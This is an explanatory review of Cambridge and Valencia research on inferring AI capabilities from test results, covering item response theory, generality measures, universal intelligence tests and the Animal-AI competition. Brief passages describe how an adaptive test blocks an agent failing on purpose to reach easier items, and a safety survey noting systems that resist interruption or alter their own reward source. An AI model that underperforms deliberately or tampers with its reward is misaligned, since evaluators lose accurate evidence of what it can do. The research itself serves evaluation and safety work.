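# Cambridge research on measuring AI capabilities and reporting evaluation results

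## What capability measurement is, and who does it at Cambridge

Capability measurement is the attempt to infer from an AI system's test results what it can do on untested tasks. It borrows from psychometrics, the science of psychological measurement, where researchers have worked on the same problem in people for over a century, and from the study of animal minds, where the subject cannot explain how it solved a puzzle. Two research centres at the University of Cambridge, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), have worked on capability measurement with a group in Valencia since the late 2010s. All three groups argue that people can learn little about an AI system's abilities from its scores on the usual tests.

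The usual test is a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions or problems with a rule for marking the answers. Each question is called an instance (psychometricians say "item"). Addition is a task, and "3 + 5" is an instance of it. A developer runs the system on every instance, marks the answers, and usually publishes a single number, called an aggregate score, such as the percentage correct.

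### Performance and capability

An aggregate score depends on both the system and the test. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) give the example of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model that scored 79.8% on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a school competition. That score gives no reason to expect the model to do better on a very easy problem from the examination than on a very hard one, and it is a poor guide to performance on other mathematics benchmarks.

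Performance is how well a system did on a given set of instances, and it changes when the set changes. A capability is a property of the system itself. Evaluators can't observe it directly, so they infer it from the system's successes and failures. The inference is useful if comparing the capability with the demands of a new task predicts the result. In *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation*, Burden, Voudouris and colleagues (2023) treat performance as a function of task demands and capability levels. In their simplest example, a task with seven objects to remember demands a memory level of at least seven. They add that biases, such as a preference for one colour, and noise also affect the result, so a single failure is weak evidence of a missing capability.

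A single success is weak evidence too. Voudouris, a psychologist in the Cambridge group, retells a story from 1892 about a cat that opened a latched door. The cat may have understood the latch, copied people, or found the right movements by trial and error, and each explanation leads to a different prediction about how it would handle another door. Language models of the early 2020s raised the same problem. Several correctly inferred that a character who reads "chocolate" on a bag of popcorn will believe the bag holds chocolate. When the experimenters made the bag transparent, so that the character could see the popcorn, the models still answered "chocolate". They had performed well on the first version, but that did not show they could reason about beliefs.

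The remedy is to vary the test conditions and see how performance changes. Voudouris gives the example of a self-driving car that engineers have tested on roads with more or fewer bends and in more or less fog. They can use the results to estimate separately how much fog and how many bends the car can handle, and then predict how it will do on a foggy, winding road it has never driven.

Researchers often blur the distinction between capabilities and performance in their papers' titles. The title of the paper that introduced BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks for language models, refers to quantifying the models' "capabilities". José Hernández-Orallo, one of the paper's many co-authors and the central figure in the Cambridge work, writes on a personal website that "we do not measure capabilities (only performance) there despite the title".

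### Item response theory

Psychometricians have a standard way to get from performance to ability, called item response theory. Its basic idea is to give the test-taker and the question each a position on the same scale. The widely used two-parameter logistic model, which *Measuring Competency, Not Performance* (2025) credits to work by Birnbaum in 1968, sets the probability of a correct answer at

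P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ (theta) is the ability of the test-taker, b is the difficulty of the item, and a is the item's discrimination, the slope of the curve. Only the margin θ − b matters, multiplied by a. When ability equals difficulty the margin is zero and the chance of success is one half. Take a system with ability 4.3 and items with slope 1. At difficulty 3 the margin is 1.3 and the system succeeds about 79% of the time. At difficulty 5 the margin is −0.7 and success falls to 33%. A steeper slope turns the gentle decline into something closer to a cliff:

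| Difficulty b | Success at θ = 4.3, a = 1 | Success at θ = 4.3, a = 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 91% | over 99% |
| 3 | 79% | 98% |
| 4 | 57% | 71% |
| 5 | 33% | 11% |
| 6 | 15% | under 1% |

The same arithmetic shows a problem with aggregate scores, which depend on the benchmark's mix of difficulties as well as the system's ability. This system, with ability 4.3 and slope 1, should score about 74% on a benchmark of 90 items at difficulty 3 and 10 at difficulty 5, but about 38% if the proportions are reversed.

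*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) presents both simpler and richer versions of this model. The one-parameter or Rasch model gives every item the same slope. The three-parameter model adds a floor, c, for lucky guesses: P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))). On a multiple-choice question with four options, c might be 0.25, which would raise the 33% above to 50%. The equal-slope assumption seems to fit AI systems poorly, at least on safety tests. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) reports that slopes differ roughly tenfold within each of the eight benchmarks it examines, and that statistical tests rejected the Rasch model on all of them.

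The values of θ, a and b are not known in advance, so the analyst estimates them from a table with a row for each system, a column for each item, and a 1 or 0 in each cell for right or wrong. A fitting procedure searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that make this table most probable. An item that only strong systems answer correctly receives a high difficulty estimate, and a system that answers hard, sharply discriminating items correctly receives a high ability estimate. The procedure needs each system's result on each item, so aggregate scores are not enough.

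*Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the method's ability scale has no natural origin or unit, a weakness that explains much of what the Cambridge group did next. Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty changes no prediction. The analyst therefore has to fix the scale by convention, usually by setting the average ability of the tested systems to 0 and the standard deviation to 1. If the analyst then adds twenty stronger models and refits the scale, a system that was at 0 drops below it without having changed. Burden and colleagues call such methods "populational" and consider them a bad fit for AI, where the population of systems changes constantly. Examination boards keep their scales steady by reusing some questions from year to year, but that works less well when new models were trained on the old questions or answer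 all of them correctly.

Their alternative is to anchor the scale in the tasks. Instead of estimating difficulty from who fails, the evaluator describes what an instance requires: how many objects to remember, how much fog, how many steps of logic. The amount of an ability that an instance requires is its demand level. Plotting one system's success rate against demand level gives that system's characteristic curve, which falls as the demand rises. The glossary to the version of the general-scales paper that appeared in Nature, by Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) under the same title, defines ability as the demand level at which the system has a 0.5 chance of being correct. An ability of 4.3 then has a meaning without reference to any other system: the curve crosses one half at demand level 4.3. A list of such numbers, one for each scale, is an ability profile. (The general scales themselves,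 18 of them, came only in 2025.)

### What makes a measurement good

The formula does not guarantee that θ measures the ability it is named for. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, for example, counts a safe response as a correct answer, so the fitted "ability" is a tendency to respond safely, and the mathematics works just as well. Whether a number measures the intended property needs a separate argument, and psychometricians call this question construct validity. A construct is a hidden trait, such as spatial reasoning, that researchers propose to explain behaviour across many tasks. In *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023) give the example that a valid test of numerical reasoning should depend on numerical reasoning and not on command of the language the questions are written in. A mathematics benchmark full of long word problems may fail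 that standard, since a system can lose marks by misreading the questions.

Validity is distinct from reliability, which is whether repeating a measurement gives the same result. Wang and colleagues cite personality questionnaires on which reversing the order of the questions substantially changed a language model's answers. They also warn against applying human tests to machines without examining them first. In people, for instance, fast processing is associated with high ability, but a small language model usually runs faster than a large one without being more capable.

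The approach assumes that a fairly small number of constructs underlies a very wide range of behaviour, which could be false for AI. Wang and colleagues openly take this assumption from behavioural science, quoting the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, for whom denying it meant affirming "the primary chaos of nature". Their strongest claim is that an evaluator who knew a system's communication skills, clinical reasoning and problem-solving could confidently predict its work as a medical assistant, even in practices that do not exist yet. Their evidence for this kind of prediction is about people, whose cognitive ability and self-esteem predict their school grades, and whose personality predicts their health and occupation. In 2023, the idea that such predictions would also work for AI systems was still a hypothesis to test.

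Testing it means predicting how the system will do on individual instances and checking those predictions. This work often uses two measures of prediction quality. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures ranking. It is the probability that the predictor gave a randomly chosen success a higher chance of success than a randomly chosen failure. A score of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. Calibration error is the average gap between the forecast probability and the actual success rate, across groups of instances that received the same forecast. For example, the system should succeed on about 80% of the instances with an 80% forecast.

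A predictor can have good calibration and a poor AUROC, or the reverse. If someone forecast a 79.8% chance of success for DeepSeek-R1 on every problem of the mathematics examination, the calibration error would be close to zero because the forecasts would match the overall success rate. The AUROC would be only 0.5, because the forecasts would not distinguish easy problems from hard ones. Conversely, a predictor that gave 60% before every success and 55% before every failure would have a perfect AUROC but very poor calibration. Anyone deciding whether to trust a system with a particular job needs a predictor that does well on both measures.

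These measurement questions affect safety through what developers and governments call dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a system could help cause severe harm, for example by breaking into computer networks or assisting with a biological weapon. A capability threshold is a level of capability at which a developer or regulator has said that stronger safeguards are required. Tests measure performance, so using a test result to conclude that a system has or hasn't reached a capability threshold requires justification. Burden (2024) argues in *Evaluating AI Evaluation* that the prevailing evaluation methods are fundamentally inadequate and that this increases the risks from AI. Zhou and colleagues note in the Nature supplement that underestimating a system's abilities is a particular problem for regulators concerned with safety.

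### The centres and the people

According to the Institute for Technology and Humanity, CSER exists to study and reduce risks that could lead to human extinction or civilisational collapse. The Leverhulme Centre, which CSER helped found, has a broader subject, the nature and future of intelligence. According to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from technology, the Leverhulme Trust awarded the grant for a proposal developed with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, then CSER's executive director. Both centres have been part of the Institute for Technology and Humanity since November 2023, when Cambridge launched it to house them and the Centre for Human-Inspired AI.

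The Kinds of Intelligence programme at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence does most of the measurement research. It studies machines, humans and other animals together. According to the centre, the programme ran the RECOG-AI project on the robust evaluation of cognitive capabilities from 2021 to 2023, and DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, funded it. The programme's laboratory for this work is CAPAIBLE (Cognition And Predictability in AI Behaviour Laboratory for Evaluation). Lucy Cheke and Hernández-Orallo lead the laboratory, according to the Centre for Human-Inspired AI's *Cognitive AI* page. The Valencian partner is the Valencian Research Institute for Artificial Intelligence (VRAIN), at the Universitat Politècnica de València.

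Hernández-Orallo has posts at both places, as Director of Research at the Leverhulme Centre and as a professor on partial leave in Valencia. His 2017 book, *The Measure of All Minds*, set out a common approach to evaluating natural and artificial intelligence. According to the University of Cambridge, he now also sits on the scientific panel of the EU AI Office, which oversees general-purpose AI models under European law. Cheke came to the work as an experimental psychologist who had spent years testing learning and memory in animals, children and adults. An OECD speaker's biography describes an emphasis on the "pattern, rather than sum, of performance", which fairly summarises the programme's method.

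John Burden, a computer scientist, is the main personal link with the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). Burden was a research associate there by September 2020, when CSER's *Meet the Researcher* (2020) said the work focused on the capability and generality of AI systems. The 2024 paper on the failings of evaluation carries both centres' names. CSER now lists Burden as a former senior research associate, and Burden co-directs Kinds of Intelligence with the philosopher Henry Shevlin.

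Ryan Burnell, a cognitive psychologist, was at the Leverhulme Centre from 2021 to 2023 and was first author of the 2023 Science article that called for instance-level results. Burnell's CV lists later positions at the Alan Turing Institute and then Google DeepMind. Lorenzo Pacchiardi, who trained in statistics and machine learning at Oxford, works on evaluating language models at the Leverhulme Centre and previously worked on technical standards for the EU's AI Act, according to the OECD. Lexin Zhou, first author of the general-scales paper, studied under Hernández-Orallo in Valencia and then took a master's degree at Cambridge. Zhou then spent a year at Microsoft Research and began a doctorate at Princeton in September 2025.

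The author list of that paper shows that the work is a joint effort. Cambridge Judge Business School describes the study as led by the University of Cambridge (*New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks*, 2026). Seven of the paper's 26 authors give the Leverhulme Centre as an affiliation and seven give VRAIN; Zhou and Hernández-Orallo give both. Others come from Microsoft Research Asia, Princeton, the Educational Testing Service (an American company that designs examinations) and elsewhere in Cambridge, including the Psychometrics Centre at the business school.

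None of the 26 lists CSER, which has played a smaller part in the research, much of it in the earlier years. Ó hÉigeartaigh co-authored the paper with Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues on a measure of generality, as well as later papers on the usefulness and predictability of general-purpose systems. Burden did some of the evaluation work while employed at CSER.

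## Early theory of measuring any mind, to 2021

Testers set the average IQ of a human population at 100 and score each person relative to it. Nobody can say which programs would belong in such an average for machines. For this reason, Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe, a computer scientist at Monash University in Australia, rejected the "machine intelligence quotients" that some engineers had proposed in their paper *Measuring universal intelligence* (2010). They wanted a test that could score a person, an ape, a robot or something not yet built without comparing it with other test-takers. They planned to work out how hard a task is from the task itself, before anyone attempts it.

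### Difficulty from the shortest solution

They took their measure of difficulty from algorithmic information theory, the mathematical study of how briefly a computer program can describe something. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of letters is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that prints it. A string with a simple rule has a short program, and a string with no pattern needs a program about as long as itself. No procedure can compute this length for every string, so Hernández-Orallo used a variant by the computer scientist Leonid Levin that also charges for running time:

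Kt(x) = the smallest value of (length of p + log of the steps p takes), over all programs p that print x

In the late 1990s he used it to build the C-test, a set of letter series of rising complexity. The series a, d, g, j has complexity 9, and the next letter is m. The series c, a, b, d, b, c, c, e, c, d has complexity 14, and the next letter is d. He left out any series that another rule of similar complexity could also explain, so each had one defensible answer. People's scores on the test correlated highly with their scores on an ordinary IQ test, although nobody had used human results to set the difficulties.

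In 2003, simple programs written by Sanghi and Dowe scored about as well as people on standard IQ tests, according to *Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests* (2011). Hernández-Orallo and Dowe concluded that series completion covers at most a part of intelligence, and they turned to tests in which the subject acts and receives rewards.

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had already defined intelligence in those terms. Their measure adds up the expected reward of an agent (anything that acts, animal or program) in every computable environment, weighting each environment by 2^−K, where K is its Kolmogorov complexity. Nobody can administer this as a test, because there are infinitely many environments, each goes on for ever, and K is uncomputable. The weights also favour trivial environments. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe calculated that the 16 or so simplest would carry about 95% of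 the weight.

### The anytime intelligence test

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe fixed these faults. They replaced K with a computable measure, the length of an environment's program plus the logarithm of its slowest response time. They excluded environments where an agent can reach a point after which its actions no longer affect its rewards. They also required environments to be balanced, with rewards between −1 and 1 and an average reward of 0 for an agent acting at random.

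In one of their examples, a robot faces three cells, with a white ball in one and a black ball in another. The robot presses one of three buttons, gaining a point if the button matches the white ball and losing one if it matches the black. The white ball is in the first cell half the time, so always pressing the first button averages 1/2. Always pressing the second, or always pressing the third, averages −1/4. Pressing at random averages 0, so the environment qualifies.

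The test then runs as follows:

1. Set the complexity level at 1 and the time limit at one microsecond.
2. Choose an unused environment at or just below that level. If none is left, raise the level by 1 and look again.
3. Let the agent act until the time runs out, and record its average reward, r.
4. Change the level from ξ to ξ + ξr/2, and multiply the time limit by 1.5.
5. Repeat until the examiner stops the test. The score is the mean of r over all the environments used.

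An agent at level 8 moves up to level 10 if its average reward is 0.5 and drops to level 6 if it is −0.5. The time limit starts at one microsecond, which is too short for a person to do anything, so a person scores 0 in the early rounds. The limit passes one second after about 35 rounds and two minutes after about a dozen more. The test is called "anytime" because the examiner can stop it at any time and still have an estimate.

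The rules also block two ways of cheating. An agent might fail on purpose to get back to easy environments, but the level falls in proportion to the negative reward, which counts toward its score. An agent might also act at random until it happened to be ahead and then stop, so the formula for average reward gradually discounts the latest rewards of an agent that has stopped acting.

The test proved hard to use, partly because a complex environment is not necessarily difficult. If an environment's only hard part appears after one particular sequence of ten two-way choices, for example, an agent acting at random has a 1 in 1,024 chance of ever seeing it. Complexity also depends on the choice of reference programming language, which matters most for short programs, the kind a brief test uses. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe did not know how long a person or an ape would need for a reliable score.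 Nor had they proved that a capable agent's score stays above zero in a very long test, where the level keeps rising towards environments the agent can barely handle.

The prototype's results were worse than these obstacles suggested, and *On the universality of cognitive tests* (2013), by Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, concluded that it did not measure intelligence properly. Data reanalysed in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (2021), by Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, illustrate the problem. On an interactive test of this type, people and Q-learning, a basic trial-and-error algorithm, showed similar capability. It is far more likely that the test missed most of what people can do than that Q-learning was as intelligent as people. Other researchers kept trying, and *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*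 (2011) endorsed the aim and offered a test that approximates Legg and Hutter's definition more directly.

*Universal psychometrics* (Hernández-Orallo, Dowe and Hernández-Lloreda, 2014) gave a name to the wider project of measuring cognitive abilities in any system, including the whole "machine kingdom". The 2017 book *The Measure of All Minds* proposed Levin's Kt as a universal measure of difficulty, and weighted all possible tasks by giving more weight to those that take fewer resources to solve. In an accompanying post, *warning intelligence not included*, Hernández-Orallo (2017) argued that "human-level" intelligence was becoming a poor yardstick as technology altered people themselves and people and machines began to work as hybrids. He also said that comparing humans, animals and machines was urgent for safety.

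### Item response theory applied to classifiers

The Valencian group also tried the standard psychometric method, which does depend on a population. In *Item response theory in AI*, Martínez-Plumed, Prudencio and colleagues (2019) treated classifiers as the test-takers and the examples in a dataset as the test items. A classifier is a program that sorts examples into categories, such as patients with and without heart disease. The paper's acknowledgements list grants for two stays by Hernández-Orallo at the Leverhulme Centre.

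*Making Sense of Item Response Theory in Machine Learning*, an earlier conference paper from 2016 by Martínez-Plumed, Prudêncio and colleagues, describes the experiments in detail. They trained 128 classifiers from 15 families and added artificial ones for comparison, including one that was always right, one that was always wrong and three that guessed. They recorded which examples each classifier got right, then fitted the three-parameter item response formula to estimate each example's difficulty, discrimination and guessing floor, and each classifier's ability.

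As expected, an example's difficulty closely tracked the share of classifiers that got it wrong. In one artificial dataset of 200 examples, the experimenters had deliberately corrupted 20 labels. The fit gave negative discrimination to exactly those 20 examples, which means that weaker classifiers tended to get them right and stronger ones tended to get them wrong. The stronger classifiers had learned the real pattern, which the corrupted labels contradicted. For one corrupted example, the fitted values imply that a classifier with ability −2 had an 83% chance of success and one with ability 1 had a 4% chance.

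So negative discrimination can be used to find bad labels without inspecting the data, but it also distorts the ability estimates. Many ordinary classifiers received a higher ability than the artificial one that was never wrong, because the formula lowers the ability estimate for a correct answer on an example with negative discrimination. Once the experimenters removed these examples, the perfect classifier ranked first. Removing them is less safe on real data. In a heart disease dataset with no added noise, the examples with negative discrimination lay among patients of the opposite class, and they could have been mislabelled or just unusual.

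The guessing floor did not measure guessing. The six examples whose values the paper prints had floors from 0 to 0.71, though with three categories one might expect a floor near a third. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues decided to treat the floor as an extra degree of freedom for fitting the curve.

They also plotted each classifier's accuracy against the difficulty of the examples, an early form of the characteristic curve. On the heart data, a nearest-neighbour method, which copies the labels of the most similar known cases, had an overall accuracy of 93%. It was the best of nine classifiers on easy and medium examples but the second worst on the hardest sixth, which the overall figure would not have shown.

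The method was less useful for prediction. *Item Response Theory for NLP* (2024), a tutorial that Hernández-Orallo helped present, points out that a new item has no difficulty value until other systems have attempted it, so the fitted model cannot predict success on it.

### Generality as a measured quantity

*Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018) added a fourth indicator, generality, to difficulty, discrimination and ability. The 2021 paper on general intelligence, whose authors included Cheke and Ó hÉigeartaigh, gave the full definition. It starts from the premise that an agent with limited resources can't solve everything, so the most one can ask of a general agent is that it solves all tasks up to some level of difficulty.

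Let ψ(h) be an agent's success rate on tasks of difficulty h. Then

- capability: Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh, the area under the characteristic curve
- spread: S = √(2M − Ψ²), where M = ∫ h·ψ(h) dh
- generality: Γ = 1/S

M is large when many of the successes come at high difficulties. If an agent solves everything up to difficulty Ψ and nothing beyond it, M equals Ψ²/2, the spread is zero and generality is infinite. Failures on easy tasks, balanced by successes on hard ones, raise M and lower generality. Two invented agents with equal capability show the difference:

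| | Agent A | Agent B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Success at difficulty 0 to 4 | 100% | 50% |
| Success at difficulty 4 to 6 | 50% | 50% |
| Success at difficulty 6 to 10 | 0% | 50% |
| Capability Ψ | 5 | 5 |
| M | 13 | 25 |
| Spread S | √(26 − 25) = 1 | √(50 − 25) = 5 |
| Generality Γ | 1 | 0.2 |

On a test with equal numbers of items at every difficulty, both agents would score 50%. Someone who needed an easy job done could rely on A, but B would have only an even chance of doing it. The measure has practical appeal because a fully general agent that solves one task also solves every easier one, so its failures are predictable.

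Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied the measure to people, other animals and machines, using a normalised version that runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for agents whose success does not depend on difficulty. They reused the C-test's letter series with 48 people and 12 programs. Two programs that looked for arithmetic progressions scored high on capability but lower than most people on generality, because they solved some hard series and failed simple ones that followed a different kind of rule. In a maze test, about 13% of 496 people had negative generality, meaning they did worse on the easy mazes than on the hard ones.

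They also tested psychologist Charles Spearman's old hypothesis that general intelligence is less pronounced in more able groups. If it held for the new measures, generality should fall as capability rises. In 11 of 13 comparisons, the correlation between the two was positive or practically zero. The largest, 0.92 for object recognition, deserves little weight because the range of difficulties was narrow and the authors warn that the set-up may have produced the result.

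"Generality" here has a narrower meaning than in everyday use. An agent that solves every letter series up to a high difficulty gets a high generality score on a letter-series test, even if it can do nothing else. The measure can show that an agent is weak at a kind of problem only if the test includes that kind.

### The early safety papers

Two papers linked to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) brought this work to AI safety. One was *Surveying Safety-relevant AI Characteristics* (2019), by Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, including Shahar Avin and Ó hÉigeartaigh of CSER. It catalogued features that could make an AI system more or less dangerous. Some concern the system itself, such as whether it runs for long periods without a reset, which gives it time to drift from its design. Others concern whether an operator can interrupt it, or whether it can alter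 its own source of reward.

The survey's entry closest to measurement separates a system's internal goal from the score evaluators give it. A maze-solving program may aim to get out as fast as possible while a competition rewards the fewest repeated steps. A poor score is then weak evidence of how well the program pursues its own goal. The survey is a taxonomy with no experiments, and its authors acknowledge that it does not fully treat quantitative features such as performance and generality. Hernández-Orallo and Ó hÉigeartaigh led a project on the risks of general AI that focused on generality, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Paradigms of Artificial General Intelligence and Their Associated Risks*.

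Burden and Hernández-Orallo (2020) argued in *Exploring AI Safety in Degrees* that writers on AI risk conflate three properties that can vary separately: capability, generality and control. They defined control as how reliable and deliberate an agent's actions are. Greater capability makes an agent harder to predict, particularly once the agent is more capable than its overseers. A general agent has more ways to cause harm, but it is dependable on easy tasks.

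To make this exact, they described a toy grid world in which an agent must reach a goal square within a fixed number of steps and may fall into pits. A grid's difficulty is the chance that a randomly wandering agent fails. Control is the maximum possible entropy, or unpredictability, of the squares visited, minus the agent's actual entropy. Risk is the probability of falling into a pit.

They argued from these definitions that more control means less risk, because an agent that rarely strays from a successful path rarely meets a pit. They reported no runs of any agent in the grid, so the claim rests on the argument alone. The argument has a gap, because they averaged control only over grids where the agent was likely to succeed, but averaged risk over all grids. An agent could therefore become steadier in grids where it already succeeds and still walk into pits in the others. They added that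 deliberate behaviour is reassuring only if the agent's goals are safe.

### Whether a universal scale exists

All of this depends on having the right measure of difficulty, and there may be no single right one. In the 2021 paper, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues compared 419 classifiers on a standard exercise, identifying the species of 150 iris flowers, and rated each flower's difficulty by two reasonable measures. A neural network had the highest capability when difficulty was based on how many similar flowers belong to other species, but a linear discriminant, a much simpler method, had the highest when difficulty was based on how many conditions a decision tree needs to identify the flower. Which classifier was the most general also depended on the measure used.

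A low generality score is ambiguous for the same reason. Ten rats had to tell a new smell from up to 71 earlier ones, and the number of smells made little difference to their success. This could mean that the rats were erratic or that the number of smells isn't what makes the task hard for a rat, and the formula can't distinguish the two.

Dowe and Hernández-Orallo replied in 2013 that a universal test keeps the task the same for every subject and changes only the interface, such as by using bananas for an ape and numbers for a program. They argued that researchers should ask which tasks allow this, instead of whether universal tests are possible at all. The 2021 paper is similarly modest, suggesting that a universal measure of difficulty "may even be possible" and that imperfect measures made for one kind of task are already useful.

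In the letter series, difficulty values computed without any human data predicted fairly well which problems people would find hard. This is a fair defence of comparing different minds on the same kind of task. It does not establish a common scale across tasks, because these results don't show that a letter series of difficulty 9 is as hard as a maze of difficulty 9.

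## Inferring abilities from animal-style tests, 2019 to 2023

Animal psychologists have many tests that don't require language. In 2019 researchers from Imperial College London, Valencia and Cambridge, all affiliated with the Leverhulme Centre, adapted many of these tests for a simulated arena called Animal-AI. They then held a competition, the Animal-AI Olympics, in which programs took the tests instead of animals. The Cambridge group later used the results to develop ways to infer a system's abilities from its pattern of successes and failures.

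### The arena and the competition

An agent in Animal-AI sees a small walled arena as an image and can move forwards or backwards or turn left or right. Coloured balls stand for food. Touching a yellow ball adds points, touching a green one adds points and ends the test, and touching a red one ends the test in failure. The score also falls over time. Experimenters can add walls, ramps and movable boxes to recreate animal laboratory apparatus. To force a choice, they start the agent on a raised platform that it can step off but not climb back onto.

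Crosby, Beyret and colleagues (2020), in *The Animal-AI Testbed and Competition*, describe 900 tests in 12 categories, made up of 300 tasks with three variants each. In a detour task, food sits behind a barrier or inside a transparent cylinder, and the agent must first move away from the food to reach it. In a hidden-object task, food moves out of sight and the agent must work out where it went. In a delayed-reward task, taking the green food within easy reach would end the test, so the agent earns more by waiting for yellow food that is rolling towards it. An agent passes a test by scoring above a threshold, which usually means collecting as much food as possible in the time allowed.

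Sixty teams had four months to train an agent. They could build any practice arenas they liked, but the organisers kept the tests secret and told each team only how many its agent had passed. *The Animal-AI Environment* (2019) explains that the tests were kept secret because in most AI research the test tasks are nearly identical to the training tasks.

Most teams used deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error from rewards. The winning agent, Trrrrr, got a small bonus in training for moving upwards, so it learned to seek out ramps. The organisers compared the entries with a simple hand-written program that steered towards food-coloured pixels:

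| Tests passed | Hand-written program | Average of entries that beat it overall | Best entry in the category |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Y-shaped mazes | 72.5% | 76.3% | 88.4% |
| Delayed reward | 32.1% | 29.0% | 50.0% |
| Falling and supported objects | 40.7% | 30.6% | 44.4% |
| Detours | 0% | 17.5% | 31.1% |
| Hidden objects | 0% | 8.0% | 25.6% |
| Tool use | 0.8% | 3.4% | 9.5% |

The trained agents did better on detours and hidden objects, where heading straight for the food fails, but even the best failed most of these tests. On falling objects, the average entry did worse than the pixel-follower. Crosby and colleagues watched the agents and found that many did not recognise food in the top half of their view, so they could fail a gravity test for reasons unrelated to gravity. This was probably because they had trained with food on the ground.

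### A comparison with children

*Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* (2022) describes an experiment in which 52 children aged 6 to 10 played 40 of the tasks online. The experimenters compared them with 30 of the competition's agents, after excluding those that could not manage the easiest tasks. On average, the children earned 61% of the available points and the agents 34%. The two groups did about equally well on two of the ten levels, basic navigation and simple choices, and the children did significantly better on the other eight. The two best agents ranked at about the 22nd percentile of the children. The children also found tool use hard, although at least six of them solved each task.

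Small changes to a task could make even a strong agent perform badly. Trrrrr did well on a detour around a Y-shaped fence when the food was inside the Y, but very poorly when Trrrrr started inside and the food was at the point.

The comparison was imperfect. The children had twice as long as the agents for each task and could learn from one task to the next. The agents received their speed as numbers, while the children had to read theirs off a display. The children's results varied with their experience of joystick games and showed no clear relation to age, so the test partly measured gaming skill. Still, the children's successes show that the tasks could be solved in this form, which the organisers had only assumed.

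### "Not a Number"

An agent's competition score was still an aggregate, so it depended on the mix of easy and hard tests. In *Not a Number*, Burnell, Burden and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the results of 68 agents on 99 of the simplest tasks, which required only fetching food in an open arena. They could do this because the organisers had kept the result of every test. In 2023, the group would ask all AI researchers to publish results in this detail. They drew on theory to choose three features that should affect success: the food's size, its distance, and whether it started in front of or behind the agent. They also chose two that should not, the food's colour and whether it lay to the left or right. They coded these features by hand for each task, then plotted success against them. One kind of plot, the agent characteristic grid, has size on one axis and distance on the other, with each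 cell coloured by the agent's success rate.

Two agents, Juohmaru and Sparklemotion, had similar success rates but very different grids. Juohmaru did well when the food was large and close, and failed more often as it got smaller or farther away. Sparklemotion's failures were scattered across the grid, and a separate plot showed that it did better with food on its left than on its right. Juohmaru would be the safer choice for a job with large, close targets. The two success rates may have been less similar than the example suggests, since Burden and colleagues later reported 54% for Juohmaru and 36% for Sparklemotion on a set of 69 tasks.

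Burnell and colleagues also tested whether the features helped predict results. They trained a decision tree on three quarters of the results and used it to predict the rest. Predictions from each agent's average success rate were wrong 33.6% of the time. The tree was wrong 19.7% of the time with all the features and 20.6% with just the three relevant ones.

The real gain was probably smaller, because the predictor based on averages seems to have guessed at random in proportion to each agent's average. For an agent that succeeds 70% of the time, this is wrong 42% of the time, while predicting success every time is wrong only 30% of the time. The success rates on the later set of 69 tasks imply that always predicting each agent's more common result would have been wrong about 22% of the time. The mean squared error of the forecast probabilities is a fairer comparison, and it fell from 0.176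 to 0.148.

They also proposed measuring capability as the average of the success rates in a grid's cells, which does not change if a tester adds more easy trials to one cell. In these data, this measure correlated at 0.96 with the plain success rate, so it would make a real difference only if the mix of tasks changed. The grids are also limited to two features at a time and don't show how several abilities combine to produce a success.

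### How a measurement layout works

Burden and colleagues addressed that problem in 2023 with the measurement layout, a hierarchical Bayesian network. Such a network is a diagram of quantities connected by arrows, where an arrow from A to B means that the probability of B depends on A. The known quantities are the demands of each instance and whether the agent passed it. The unknown ones are the agent's abilities, biases, and a noise level for results that nothing else explains. Intermediate quantities, such as how well the agent navigates on a particular instance, lie between these. An expert decides where the arrows go and writes a formula for each connection.

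Software then uses the network in two directions. It first works backwards from the agent's results, assuming little or nothing about its abilities, to estimate the ability levels that best explain its successes and failures, with a margin of uncertainty for each. It then works forwards, combining those estimates with the demands of a new instance to give a probability of success. This can be done for a single agent, without a population of agents.

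Suppose an agent sees food disappear behind one of three walls and fails to fetch it. To succeed, it needs object permanence (the understanding that things continue to exist when out of sight), memory of which wall hid the food, and the ability to navigate there. It could have failed because it lacks any of these. If the agent passes other tasks that require navigation and memory but not object permanence, it probably lacks object permanence. Burden and colleagues call this kind of inference "triangulation".

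As a simplified example, suppose the agent has an even chance of having each ability. It passes a task 90% of the time if it has all the abilities the task needs, and 10% of the time otherwise. After the failure, the chance that it lacks object permanence is 56%, and the chances for memory and navigation are the same. The agent then passes one task that needs only navigation and another that needs navigation and memory. The chance that it lacks object permanence rises to 82%, and the chances for memory and navigation fall to 18% and 4%. More tasks of each kind would reduce the remaining doubt.

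Real layouts use ability levels in place of simple presence or absence. For the competition data, Burden and colleagues used two main formulas:

- navigation success = σ(navigation ability − distance × (1 + behind/2) + side bias)
- visual success = σ(visual ability − smallness of the food)

Here σ(x) is 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), the same curve as in item response theory. "Behind" is 1 if the food starts behind the agent, 0.5 if it starts to one side and 0 if it starts in front. The side bias helps or hurts depending on whether the food lies on the agent's preferred side. The layout multiplies the two results because good navigation is no use to an agent that can't see the food. If one ability could make up for another, the expert would add them instead. The noise level pulls the product towards a constant.

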